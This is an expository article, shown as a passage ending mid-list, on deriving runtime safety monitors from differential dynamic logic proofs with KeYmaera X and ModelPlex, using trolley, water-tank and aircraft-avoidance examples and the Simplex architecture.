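# Runtime safety checks derived from differential dynamic logic proofs

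## What a safety proof says about a model, and what it leaves open about the machine

Differential dynamic logic (dL), developed mainly by the computer scientist André Platzer, is a formal logic for stating and proving what programs with differential equations can and cannot do. Engineers and researchers apply it to moving machines steered by computers. The computer acts in steps, and the machine keeps moving between them according to the laws of physics. A dL proof covers both the computer's actions and the machine's motion in every case the model permits, while a test covers only the runs that somebody tried. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, on obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway control and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, according to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

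A safety proof in differential dynamic logic is about a mathematical model. A runtime safety check connects the proof to a real machine. The check is a formula that the onboard computer evaluates during operation to determine whether the proof covers the machine's last step or the one it is about to take.

### A program with physics in it

A dL model takes the form of a hybrid program, which mixes discrete control steps with continuous motion. Suppose a trolley runs along a straight track towards a buffer. Its distance from the buffer is d, its speed towards the buffer is v, and its controller sets the speed anew at least every T seconds. The whole system fits in two lines:

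```
( (v := 0  ∪  (v := *; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ d/T)));
  t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} )*
```

The first line is the controller. The assignment `v := 0` stops the trolley. The statement `v := *` sets v to an arbitrary real number, and the test after the question mark discards the run if that number fails the condition. Together they let the controller pick any speed too low to carry the trolley past the buffer within T seconds. The sign `∪` means that either branch may run, and a semicolon means "and then".

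The second line resets a stopwatch t and then runs the plant, the physical part of the system. The distance shrinks at rate v while the stopwatch runs. The condition after the ampersand, called the evolution domain, must hold throughout the motion. Here it is a time limit. The motion may end at any moment up to T, so control cycles can vary in length. The star at the end repeats everything any number of times, including zero.

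A real controller computes one particular speed, but the model leaves the speed open so that the proof covers every speed the test allows. The proof then also holds for any controller installed later, as long as its choices pass the test. The set of actions that the proved model allows in each state is called the control envelope. Writing out the real controller in full is sometimes impractical. Platzer estimates that an explicit version of ACAS X would have about half a trillion cases.

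A state gives each variable a real number, and the meaning of a hybrid program is the set of pairs (before, after) of states that it can connect. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, define this set statement by statement:

| Statement | Pairs (before, after) that it connects |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | The states agree, except that x now has the value that e had before |
| `x := *` | The states agree, except that x may have any value |
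| `?Q` | The two states are the same, and Q is true in them |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | A solution of the equation leads from one to the other, and Q is true all along it, both ends included |
| `a ∪ b` | All pairs of a and all pairs of b |
| `a; b` | Some middle state completes a pair of a and begins a pair of b |
| `a*` | Zero or more rounds of a lead from one to the other |

With T = 2 seconds and the trolley 10 metres from the buffer, one round can end with v = 3, t = 2 and d = 4, but no run of the program ends with the same v and t and d = 5. The pairs of start and end states don't include the path in between, which suits a machine whose sensors take readings only at intervals.

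### All runs and some run

The box formula [a]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of the program a from that state. The diamond formula ⟨a⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. From 10 metres away, every round of the trolley program ends with d ≥ 0, so the box formula for d ≥ 0 is true. The box formula for d ≥ 5 is false because the trolley may move fast enough to end with d < 5, but the diamond formula for d ≥ 5 is true because the trolley may also stand still.

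Safety must be stated with the box modality, which covers every run the model permits, so a single run that ends in a collision makes the model unsafe.

The model allows many possible steps, and a monitor checks whether the step the machine took is one of them. If x stands for the values before the step and x⁺ for the values observed after it, the step fits the model exactly when the diamond formula ⟨a⟩(x = x⁺) is true, meaning that some run of the model leads from x to x⁺. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use box proofs to establish that the model's behaviour is safe, and diamond proofs to find the conditions for recognising that behaviour in a machine.

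A box formula is true of any program that has no runs, so a modeller who writes a test that nothing can pass can prove any postcondition. A careless evolution domain causes a similar problem. If the trolley's domain also contained d ≥ 0, motion in the model would end at the buffer, and a proof would go through for every speed. The corresponding condition is harmless in a model of a bouncing ball, because the ground really does stop the ball, but for the trolley it would assume away the collision that the proof is supposed to exclude.

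### The shape of a safety theorem

The safety theorems in the cases that follow have, with variations, the shape

`A → [(ctrl; plant)*]S`

If the starting condition A holds, S holds after any number of rounds of control and physics. Because the motion in the model may end at any instant, the theorem also covers the moments between control steps. For the trolley, A is d ≥ 0 together with T > 0, and S is d ≥ 0.

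Nobody can go through an unlimited number of rounds one at a time. The proof relies instead on a loop invariant J, a condition that has to meet three obligations:

- A → J: it holds at the start.
- J → [ctrl; plant]J: if it holds before a round, it holds after it.
- J → S: it implies safety.

The trolley's invariant can be d ≥ 0 itself, which leaves only the middle obligation to prove. The prover breaks down the program by fixed rules. It splits a box around a choice into one box for each branch, and both must hold. If the controller stops the trolley, the distance does not change. Otherwise the prover must show that the remaining distance d − vt is at least 0 for all v between 0 and d/T and all t between 0 and T, which is a statement of real arithmetic that no longer contains the program.

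Quantifier elimination rewrites a real-arithmetic formula containing "for all" or "there is" into an equivalent one without them. For example, "for all t from 0 to T, d − vt ≥ 0" becomes d ≥ 0 ∧ d − vT ≥ 0. The computation required can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between the two quantifiers, but engineers do it before deployment, so the running machine only has to put numbers into the result.

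Most systems need an invariant stronger than S. Platzer's standard example is a ball that falls from height H and bounces without loss, where S is 0 ≤ x ≤ H for its height x. S can hold at the start of a round and then fail, because a ball at height H that is moving upwards satisfies S but rises above H a moment later. Adding the equation 2gx = 2gH − v², which relates the ball's height to its velocity v and gravity g, gives an invariant that works. The prover can confirm the equation without solving the equations of motion, by checking that both sides change at the same rate. KeYmaera X can generate some invariants automatically, but when it fails, someone who understands the design has to help.

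A finished proof deserves a good deal of trust as mathematics. Soundness depends on fewer than 2,000 lines of KeYmaera X's code, and researchers have checked the calculus in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. But KeYmaera X uses an external solver, Mathematica or Z3, for real arithmetic, so trusting the proof also means trusting that solver, unless the user asks for separate evidence of those steps.

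### Where the theorem stops

The trolley theorem is true, but a real trolley built to match it would crash. Suppose the trolley is 10 metres from the buffer with T = 2, and the controller sets v to 5 metres per second, which passes the test. Two seconds later d is 0 and the controller sets v to 0. The model trolley stops instantly because an assignment takes no time, but a real trolley needs time to brake, so it hits the buffer at 5 metres per second.

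A better model would include brakes, but it would still leave out something else, such as wet rails. Platzer points out that anyone can rename `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and prove it again, but doing so doesn't make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for real balls, which lose height with each bounce.

Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, list what may be wrong with each part of the theorem. The safety condition S may not be the property that matters. The initial assumption A may be so strict that the machine could never be started under it. The modelled controller may differ from the installed one, and the modelled physics from the real physics. Mitsch and Platzer add the usual causes of such differences: faults, uncertain sensor readings, disturbed actuators, dynamics that the modeller simplified to make a proof possible, and overly strong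 assumptions about other agents. Any of these would create a mismatch on the trolley's track. For example, the sensor may read 10 metres when the true distance is 9.5, the motor may deliver slightly more speed than the controller ordered, or someone may push a second trolley onto the rails.

The controller model used in a safety proof can be simpler than the installed controller. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) proves safety for a model of the component that makes a car follow its planned path in Autoware, an open-source driving platform. The real component filters its speed errors and uses past values to compute an acceleration. The model omits these steps and allows any acceleration within certain limits. The proof does not establish that the software keeps to those limits, so Ishii investigated this separately on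 recorded simulation runs.

A further proof could in principle close the gap by showing that every pair of states the machine can produce is also a pair of the model. A controller that chooses lower speeds than the model allows would pass, and so would one that runs more often than every T seconds, though not one that runs less often. But the machine's set of pairs is unknown, and any description of it is another model that would also need to be justified. It is still possible to examine the pairs as they occur, while the machine runs.

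### The older idea: Simplex

Engineers were guarding untrusted controllers at runtime well before anyone derived checks from dL proofs. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described Simplex, which was meant to let factories and armed forces upgrade their control software without fear. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager refused a proven process improvement because the last software change had brought the whole process down. Redundant computers that vote on each output do not solve this problem, because the others outvote a minority running the new software, and if a majority runs it, a bug in it makes the system fail.

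Sha and colleagues allowed the versions to disagree as long as each kept the plant within stated limits, and they used a trusted safety controller as a backup for the new version. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite its control software while it was balancing, and add any bugs they liked, without making it balance worse.

In its general form, Simplex has an untrusted controller that normally runs the system, a simple trusted controller as a fallback, and a switch between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha identifies the same principle in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's second controller is based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747, and its more complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can hold stable. The fallback can be very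 simple. According to the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The trolley's fallback would be `v := 0`, but its brakes can't stop it instantly.

Safety then depends on when the system switches to the fallback. Sha's rule rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, even when nobody can tell whether they are correct. To apply it, an engineer has to know the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025) that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. That leaves the engineer with the hardest part of the job, finding the switching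 condition and showing that it is correct.

If the engineer draws the region too large, the switch acts too late. If it is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily and the better controller rarely runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, still say the architecture's success depends on getting this region right, and they sort existing remedies by their drawbacks. Conditions worked out in advance are quick to evaluate but only as good as the certificates behind them. Proofs computed during operation are the most permissive but may not finish in time on a small onboard computer. Fixed shapes such as ellipsoids take little computation to test against but are too cautious for nonlinear systems.

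Simplex also largely assumes that the physical model is accurate. The 1995 design compares the plant's state with limits written by an engineer, but it does not check whether the plant moves as the model behind the fallback's proof predicts. Worn brakes could therefore invalidate that proof long before the plant crosses any limit. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, keeps the Simplex arrangement but derives the check by proof from the dL model, including its physics. *VeriPhy*, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, extends the result to executable code.

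## The water tank: deriving a runtime check from a proof

ModelPlex turns a proved dL model into a formula that an onboard computer can evaluate on sensor readings. Mitsch and Platzer introduced the method at a conference in 2014 and in 2016 published a longer version in which the prover derives the formulas automatically. Both versions use the example of a water tank, which is small enough that a reader can follow the whole derivation by hand.

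The tank has a current level x and a maximum level m. A digital controller reads the level from a sensor and sets two valves, one on the inlet and one on the outlet. The model replaces the two valves with their combined effect, a flow f that is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains:

```
ctrl:   f := *; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε); t := 0
plant:  {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0}
model:  (ctrl; plant)*
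```

The controller may choose any flow that passes the test. The lower limit is −1 because the outlet can drain at most 1 litre per second. The upper limit is the free space in the tank divided by ε, the longest time that can pass before the controller acts again. If m = 1 and ε = 2 seconds, the controller may choose a flow of up to 0.25 when the level is 0.5. When the tank is full, it may only drain the tank or hold the level.

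The evolution domain contains x ≥ 0. As with the ground under the bouncing ball, physics enforces this limit, because a tank cannot hold less than no water. Nothing in the domain limits the level from above, so the proof has to show that the tank does not overflow. Writing a for one round of the program, the safety theorem is

`0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [a*](0 ≤ x ≤ m)`

The loop invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ m again. If f is positive, the level rises by at most f·ε in one round, and the test keeps f·ε within the free space m − x. If f is zero or negative, the level does not rise, and the domain keeps it from going below 0.

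### Why checking the water level comes too late

The simplest runtime check, evaluating the safety condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m at every reading, fails only after the tank has overflowed, and no fallback can undo that. Mitsch and Platzer also reject checking the loop invariant, although in many systems it is stronger than the safety condition and fails earlier. The safety proof covers only rounds that start with the invariant true, so once the invariant has failed, the proof no longer guarantees that the modelled controller, or a fallback taken from it, will keep the system safe. For the tank, the two checks are identical anyway, because the invariant and the safety condition are the same formula.

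Suppose the level is 0.5 and the controller orders a flow of 0.4. The condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is true at that moment and stays true for another 1.25 seconds. If the next reading comes after 2 seconds, the tank will already have overflowed, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. A useful check therefore has to reject the command while the level is still 0.5.

An invariant also describes only what stays true while the model runs, and the real tank may not follow the model. Suppose the controller orders zero flow at level 0.5, the inlet valve sticks open, and the next reading is 0.8. The invariant still holds, but the tank no longer follows x′ = f, and the flow limit (m − x)/ε is safe only when it does. The check therefore has to compare the real system with the whole model, including both the controller and the physics.

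### From two readings to a formula

The computer takes readings once per cycle. Each reading gives a level, a flow and the time on the stopwatch, and each pair of consecutive readings gives a state before and a state after. With x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the later values, the diamond formula for such a pair is

`⟨a*⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)`

Mitsch and Platzer prove that, for every hybrid program, a formula of this kind is true exactly when the program can run from the first state to the second, provided that the variables it never writes have the same values in both states. The water tank formula has no m⁺ or ε⁺ because the program never writes m or ε.

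The diamond formula is in principle a perfect monitor, but an onboard computer can hardly evaluate it, because it would have to search through possible numbers of rounds, choices of flow and solutions of a differential equation. ModelPlex tries to prove the diamond formula for all values, and from that attempt it derives a formula of plain arithmetic that implies the diamond formula.

The attempt is bound to fail, since most pairs of readings don't fit the model. The prover applies its rules until only arithmetic statements are left, with no program in them. ModelPlex drops the statements that are true for all values and makes the monitor from the rest, which are true for some readings and false for others. When the running computer evaluates these statements on a pair of readings and finds them true, it completes the proof for that pair.

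### Taking the program apart

The first step is to remove the loop. The program a* repeats a any number of times, including once, so ⟨a⟩P implies ⟨a*⟩P for any P. The prover therefore replaces ⟨a*⟩ with ⟨a⟩, and the computer makes up for the lost repetition by running the check every cycle.

The other statements of the program have rules of their own:

| Formula with a program | What the prover puts in its place |
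|---|---|
| ⟨b; c⟩P | ⟨b⟩⟨c⟩P |
| ⟨f := *⟩P | ∃f P |
| ⟨?Q⟩P | Q ∧ P |
| ⟨t := 0⟩P | P with 0 in place of t |
| ⟨b ∪ c⟩P | ⟨b⟩P ∨ ⟨c⟩P |

The diamond rules mirror the box rules because ⟨a⟩P is equivalent to ¬[a]¬P. Platzer lists this equivalence as an axiom. The tank's controller has no branches, so it does not need the last rule. In their conference slides, Mitsch and Platzer illustrate that rule with a model of a system that either climbs or descends. The monitor is true if the observed step fits at least one of these manoeuvres.

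Write P for the three equations x = x⁺, f = f⁺ and t = t⁺. For the tank, the rules for sequences, arbitrary assignments and tests give

`∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨t := 0⟩⟨plant⟩P )`

The plant, with its differential equation, is still inside. The flow stays constant during the motion, so after r seconds the level is x + f·r and the stopwatch shows r. The prover checks separately that this solution starts at the right value and changes at the right rate. A suitable run then exists if there is some duration r for which the domain holds at every moment s along the way and P holds at the end:

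```
∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
     ∧ ∃r ≥ 0 ( ∀s with 0 ≤ s ≤ r: (x + f·s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε)
                ∧ x⁺ = x + f·r ∧ f⁺ = f ∧ t⁺ = r ) )
```

The remaining formula contains only arithmetic, with three quantifiers. The two "there is" quantifiers are easy to remove because the readings already contain the values of their variables. The equation t⁺ = r makes the duration r equal to the measured time, and f⁺ = f makes the flow f equal to the observed one, so the prover substitutes t⁺ for r and f⁺ for f.

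Quantifier elimination removes the remaining "for all". The level moves along a straight line, so it is non-negative throughout the motion exactly when it is non-negative at both ends. The time limit holds throughout exactly when it holds at the end. The result is the tank's model monitor:

```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0
```

The first line checks the command, the second checks the physics, and the third checks whether the controller ran on time. The last line checks the part of the evolution domain that concerns the water level.

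An experienced engineer could read most of this off the program without a prover, but Mitsch and Platzer point out two easy mistakes. One is to infer the condition t⁺ = 0 from the assignment `t := 0`, although the stopwatch keeps running after the reset. The other is to check only x⁺ ≥ 0, although the evolution domain must hold at the start of the motion as well as at the end. Sound proof rules exclude both mistakes.

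Evaluating the formula takes a handful of arithmetic operations and comparisons, and the work grows in proportion to the formula's length. Rounding errors are a separate problem, discussed in the case of the ground robot and the car. With a previous level of 0.5, an ordered flow of 0.2 and 2 seconds on the stopwatch, the monitor passes if the new level reading is exactly 0.9. If the controller runs after 2.1 seconds, the monitor fails whatever the level is.

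The check also fails if the new reading is 0.95. A tank with a maximum level of 1 is safe at 0.95, but no run of the model reaches that level from 0.5 at a flow of 0.2. Real sensors and valves are never exact, so a monitor derived from this idealised model would switch to the fallback almost every cycle. Including sensor error and disturbance in the model before deriving the monitor solves this problem, as the case of the two aircraft shows.

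### What a passed check proves

Mitsch and Platzer's correctness theorem for model monitors rests on four assumptions:

- There is a proof of the safety theorem A → [a*]S.
- The first reading satisfies the starting condition A.
- The variables that the model does not write keep their values.
- Every pair of consecutive readings up to now has passed the monitor.

Under these assumptions, the latest reading satisfies S. It also satisfies the loop invariant, so the next round starts from a state that the proof covers.

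If a pair passes, a* can connect its two states. Runs of a loop joined end to end make a longer run of the same loop, so the history from the first reading to the latest is consistent with a single run of the model that starts in A. The safety theorem covers every such run.

In the tank, the assumption about constant variables applies to m and ε. An engineer who doubts it can add conditions such as ε⁺ = ε to the monitor. Taken literally, the assumption also requires quantities unrelated to safety, such as the water temperature, to stay constant. A corollary removes this restriction for variables that do not appear in the model, the safety condition or the monitor.

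The theorem covers only the moments when the computer takes readings. If a surge lifts the water above the rim and the level falls back to the predicted value before the next reading, the monitor's check still passes. Extending the theorem to the time between readings requires assuming a bound on how far the real physics can deviate from the model. The theorem also guarantees nothing once a check has failed, because the tank may already have overflowed during the cycle that the monitor rejected.

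How often a monitor raises a false alarm depends on the steps used to derive it. According to *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), ModelPlex proves either that the monitor implies the original formula or that the two are equivalent. In the tank's derivation, only the step that replaces the loop with a single round gives an implication rather than an equivalence. The rules in the table, the solution of the differential equation, the insertion of f⁺ and t⁺, and the quantifier elimination all produce equivalent formulas, so the monitor accepts exactly those pairs of readings that one round of the model can produce.

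The loop step matters when the computer misses a reading. Suppose the controller sets a flow of 0.2 for 2 seconds and then 0 for another 2 seconds, and the computer misses the reading in between. The level goes from 0.5 to 0.9, which the model allows in two rounds. But the monitor compares 0.9 with 0.5 + 0·2 = 0.5, so the check fails.

A step that is an implication but not an equivalence can only make the monitor stricter, so it cannot endanger safety. The correctness theorem holds for any formula that implies the original one, including `false`, a check that always fails and would keep the fallback running permanently. The theorem does not limit false alarms, so an engineer who wants to know how many to expect has to examine the individual steps and how well the model fits the machine.

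### Checking a command before the valves move

The model monitor checks each cycle after it ends, 2 seconds too late to stop a bad command. The controller monitor compares the state just before the controller runs with the state just after, when the command is in memory but has not yet been carried out.

Its derivation starts from the same diamond formula and needs one extra step to get rid of the motion. In a hybrid program the motion may also last zero seconds. Any state that lies in the evolution domain is therefore both the start and the end of a possible motion, and the prover may use

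`Q ∧ P → ⟨x′ = f(x) & Q⟩P`

to replace the motion with its domain Q. What remains is ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ Q), where x stands for all variables that the controller writes. For the tank this comes down to

`−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x ≥ 0`

together with the conditions t⁺ = 0 and ε ≥ 0, which hold whenever the controller has reset its stopwatch. At level 0.5 an ordered flow of 0.2 passes and 0.4 fails. The computer then discards the 0.4 and substitutes a fallback such as f = −1, which passes the test at every level up to m.

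The rejected flow of 0.4 might have done no harm. If the controller had run again after 1 second, the level would have been 0.9. But nobody can know in advance when the next cycle will come, so the proof, and therefore the monitor, allows for the full 2 seconds.

The documentation of the current software, KeYmaera X's *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging*, contains an even smaller example. A program repeatedly sets x to 1 and then lets it grow at rate 2. The prover reduces the loop to one round, skips the motion and carries out the assignment, which gives the controller monitor x⁺ = 1. This formula is an exact test of the controller, because the modelled controller only ever sets x to 1. It is much stricter than a test of the full round would be, since x can end a round at 1 or any higher value.

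The correctness theorem for controller monitors assumes that the model consists of a control part followed by a plant, and that its safety proof uses a loop invariant J. It also assumes that J holds before the controller runs, which the model monitor ensures, and that the real controller changes only the variables that the modelled controller writes. If these assumptions hold and the check passes, the modelled controller could have made the same decision, J still holds afterwards, and the modelled physics has a run that starts from the new state.

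The 2014 version of the monitor omitted the domain Q, and without Q the last of these conclusions can fail. If a command leads to a state outside the evolution domain, the model has no way to continue, and a safety proof covers that case only because there is nothing to prove.

Even with the domain included, the proof may guarantee little. Suppose the tank is empty and the controller chooses a flow of −0.5. The controller monitor passes because x ≥ 0 is true. In the model, the motion has to stop after zero seconds, because any longer motion would make the level negative. A real tank stays empty for the next 2 seconds. The model monitor then fails because the measured level is 0, while the level computed from the flow is −1. This failure does no damage, but a fallback that drains the tank will set off the alarm every time the tank runs dry, unless the engineer refines the model.

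The two monitors' failures call for different responses. A command rejected by the controller monitor has no physical effect if the computer discards it before it reaches the valves, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) classes such a violation as recoverable. By the time the model monitor fails, the water has already moved. The controller monitor, however, gives no information about the physics. Mitsch and Platzer say in their slides that it makes unverified controllers safe to run in perfect environments.

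### Both monitors on a simulated tank

Mitsch and Platzer tried the two monitors together on a simulated tank with m = 1 and a controller that ran every 2 seconds. The model monitor ran at the start of each cycle, before the controller. The controller monitor ran after the controller had chosen a command but before the command took effect.

Four seconds into the run, the controller ordered more inflow than the remaining space allowed. The controller monitor rejected the command immediately, and the fallback drained water from the tank. Normal operation then continued until second 12, when the simulation added a disturbance. For 2 seconds the level followed x′ = f + 1/20 instead of x′ = f, which raised it by 0.1 more than the model predicted. The controller had ordered a flow within its limit, so the controller monitor passed it. The model monitor's check failed on the next reading, at second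 14, and the fallback took over again before the tank could overflow.

The model monitor alone would have detected the bad command a cycle later, after it had taken effect, and the controller monitor alone would have missed the disturbance. An engineer could also replace the controller monitor by evaluating the longer formula right after each control decision, but most of that formula concerns motion that has not happened yet.

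The tank stayed safe at second 14 because, as Mitsch and Platzer note, the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to work. A controller that ordered the maximum flow allowed would have had no margin. From level 0.5, it may order a flow of 0.25, which fills the tank exactly to the rim in 2 seconds. With the same disturbance, enough water flows in to reach 1.1, and the model monitor fails only after the tank has overflowed. Catching this in advance requires a prediction monitor, which rejects a command if a disturbance of a stated size could make it unsafe.

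### Larger models

Mitsch and Platzer also tested the derivation on models from earlier verification projects: an adaptive cruise control, a system that makes cars obey variable speed limits, the European Train Control System (ETCS) and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. These models have 9 to 16 variables and other symbols, compared with 5 for the tank.

The 2014 software ran on KeYmaera 3, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. KeYmaera 3 works only on the outermost operator of a formula. At each "and", it splits the proof into two branches, and the model's remaining conditions are repeated almost unchanged across many branches. The raw monitors were therefore long and repetitive. Mitsch and Platzer used Mathematica to shorten them, but Mathematica doesn't prove that its simplifications are correct, so the prover had to check the shortened monitors from the beginning.

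In the 2016 version the prover rewrites programs wherever they stand inside a formula. It doesn't have to split the formula, all the conditions stay together in a single unfinished branch, and the steps themselves prove the result correct. No outside tool and no second check are necessary. For controller monitors, Mitsch and Platzer report these sizes, counted in arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and these times in seconds:

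| Model | Size, 2016 method | Size, older method | Synthesis, 2016 method | Recheck, older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | 3.3 | over 1,000 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | 23.4 | over 1,000 |
| Speed limit | 163 | 2,452 | 2.1 | 204.9 |

For the first three models, the new formulas are only a little shorter than the old ones, but the old sizes are for formulas that Mathematica had already simplified. Before simplification, the old cruise control and robot monitors were about ten times as long. Mathematica could not simplify the old speed-limit monitor, which kept all its 2,452 operators.

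The bigger gain is in rechecking. The safety proof of the speed-limit model has 410 steps, but proving its controller monitor correct with the older software took 226,543 steps across 31,832 branches. Deriving the monitor took 377 steps, 247 of which a person did by hand. The new software needed 7,312 steps for the same model, all of them automatic.

The synthesis times are averages over 20 runs on an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor. They are for the faster of two implementations, which computes where the next rule applies. The slower one searches the formula for the next program after every step and took 3 to 14 times as long. Engineers derive a monitor once, before deployment, so even the slower version would be acceptable for models of this size.

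The results for model monitors were worse. With the older method, they reached 1,111 operators for the cruise control and 19,850 for the speed limit, again because Mathematica could not simplify them. With the new method, Mitsch and Platzer derived only one model monitor, for the tank, and no prediction monitors, because KeYmaera X was still new and could not yet handle differential inequalities, or differential equations in general, inside diamond formulas. The tank monitor had 58 operators, compared with 32 under the older method.

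The ground robot shows why the controller monitor was so much easier to obtain. The prover cannot solve the differential equations in the robot's model, so it could not use an explicit solution as it had for the tank. It derived the controller monitor without trouble because that monitor leaves out the motion.

The evaluation uses monitors only on the simulated tank, and the rest of it covers how they are derived. Neither version reports how often the monitors would raise false alarms on a physical car, train or robot.

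### When the derivation is certain to succeed

Mitsch and Platzer prove that synthesis always works for models of the form (ctrl; plant)* that have no inner loops and whose differential equations are solvable. (For prediction monitors, the disturbance must also be a constant added to or subtracted from the rate of change.) The tank meets these conditions, but the ground robot does not.

Within this class, a procedure can decide whether any given arithmetic formula is a correct monitor for the model. An engineer can therefore shorten a monitor by hand or with an untrusted tool and use the prover to check the result, as the older software did with Mathematica's output.

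There is also a procedure that finds a monitor, because the prover can always reduce the formula to plain arithmetic. The only other things that could be left in the formula are a loop, a differential equation or a quantifier. The prover has already removed the only loop, it can solve every differential equation, and quantifier elimination removes every quantifier. In principle a computer could also list all arithmetic formulas and test them one by one until it found a correct one, but that search could return `false`, which is correct but useless as a monitor.

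The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. If a model has many variables, quantifier elimination may exhaust the computer's resources long before the prover finishes.

The current version of KeYmaera X still derives model monitors by solving the differential equations. For equations without a usable solution, it offers Euler's method, which approximates curved motion with short straight steps, but its documentation warns that this is "not a proof". A monitor derived this way may be a sensible test, but the correctness theorems do not apply to it.

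## Two aircraft and a noisy speed reading: checks under uncertainty

The tank's exact model monitor rejects a level of 0.95 where the model predicts 0.9, even if a small sensor error is the only cause. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to quantities that a machine can only measure with some error, and to actuators that don't exactly follow the controller's commands. In the paper's running example, one aircraft has to avoid another without knowing exactly how fast it is flying.

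### The flight protocol

The controlled aircraft, the ownship, flies at a constant speed v_o. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight ahead at a constant speed v. The coordinates move with the ownship, which therefore always sits at the origin and points along the x-axis. The intruder is at (x, y) and flies in direction θ. The pilot can fly straight (w = 0) or enter a circular waiting pattern (w = 1):

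```
ctrl:      (w := 0; ?straight)  ∪  (w := 1; ?circle)
plant:     {x′ = v·cos θ − v_o + w·y,  y′ = v·sin θ − w·x,  θ′ = −w}
model:     (ctrl; plant)*

straight:  v·x·sin θ − (v·cos θ − v_o)·y  >  v_o + v
circle:    v·x·sin θ − v·y·cos θ + v_o·v·cos θ  >  v_o·v + v
```

The safety condition is x² + y² > 0, meaning that the two aircraft are never in the same place.

The left side of the straight-flight test is the intruder's speed relative to the ownship, multiplied by the distance at which the two will pass each other. The relative speed can't exceed v_o + v, so if the test is true, they pass more than 1 unit apart. The circle test implies that the intruder's path stays more than 1 unit away from the ownship's circle. Every term in the circle test contains the factor v, so its result is the same for every positive v.

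The straight-flight test depends on v. Suppose v_o = 1 and the intruder is 4 units ahead and 0.4 units to the right, crossing from right to left at a right angle. The test then reduces to 3v > 1.4, which passes at a speed of 0.5 and fails at 0.4. If the speed sensor reads 0.5 and can be wrong by 0.1, the true speed could be 0.4, so the pilot is not allowed to fly straight. The waiting pattern is allowed because the circle test passes.

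The extended model therefore makes the controller test every speed that the reading leaves open. With v̂ for the reading and Δ for the largest possible error, one round is:

```
( (w := 0; ?∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] straight)
  ∪ (w := 1; ?∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] circle) );
plant;
v̂ := *; ?(v − Δ ≤ v̂ ≤ v + Δ)
```

The last line takes a new reading. Models for safety proofs usually take the reading at the start of a round, but a monitor needs both an old reading and a new one. Mitsch and Platzer prove that moving the reading to the end of the round does not require a second safety proof, as long as the reading does not appear in the loop invariant.

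The sines and cosines also mean that the differential equation has no polynomial solution to insert, as there was for the tank. The safety proof doesn't need one, because it relies on the left side of each test staying constant during the corresponding manoeuvre. For the monitor, Mitsch and Platzer replace the motion with a jump to any state in which that quantity has kept its value. This check accepts some movements that the equations don't allow, but none that would break the invariant.

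### Some speeds in the check, all speeds in the proof

The onboard computer knows v̂ but never v, so it cannot check whether the true speed fits the model. The model monitor instead asks whether some speed near the reading does:

`∃v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] ⟨round⟩ ∃v⁺ (x = x⁺ ∧ y = y⁺ ∧ θ = θ⁺ ∧ w = w⁺ ∧ v̂ = v̂⁺)`

The formula compares only measured values. The modelled intruder never changes speed, so one of the derived conditions is that two consecutive readings differ by at most 2Δ. If they are further apart, no single speed lies within Δ of both.

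A check that required every speed compatible with the first reading to be compatible with the second would reject almost all pairs of readings. With Δ = 0.1 and readings of 0.45 and 0.58, it would reject the pair even though nothing is wrong, because a speed of 0.36 is compatible with the first reading but not with the second.

However, the speed that explains the readings need not be the true one, so its existence alone does not make the real aircraft safe. The offline proof has to make up for this. Let J be the loop invariant. Mitsch and Platzer call a controller contraction-safe if this formula is valid:

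`(∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] J) → [round] (∀v ∈ [v̂ − Δ, v̂ + Δ] J)`

If J holds for every speed near the old reading, it must hold after the round for every speed near the new one.

Their theorem combines the offline proof with the runtime check. It has these assumptions:

- The controller is contraction-safe for Δ.
- Both readings are within Δ of the true value.
- J holds for every value within Δ of the first reading.
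- The second reading comes exactly one sampling period ε after the first, and the variables that the model doesn't write have not changed.
- The pair of readings passes the monitor.

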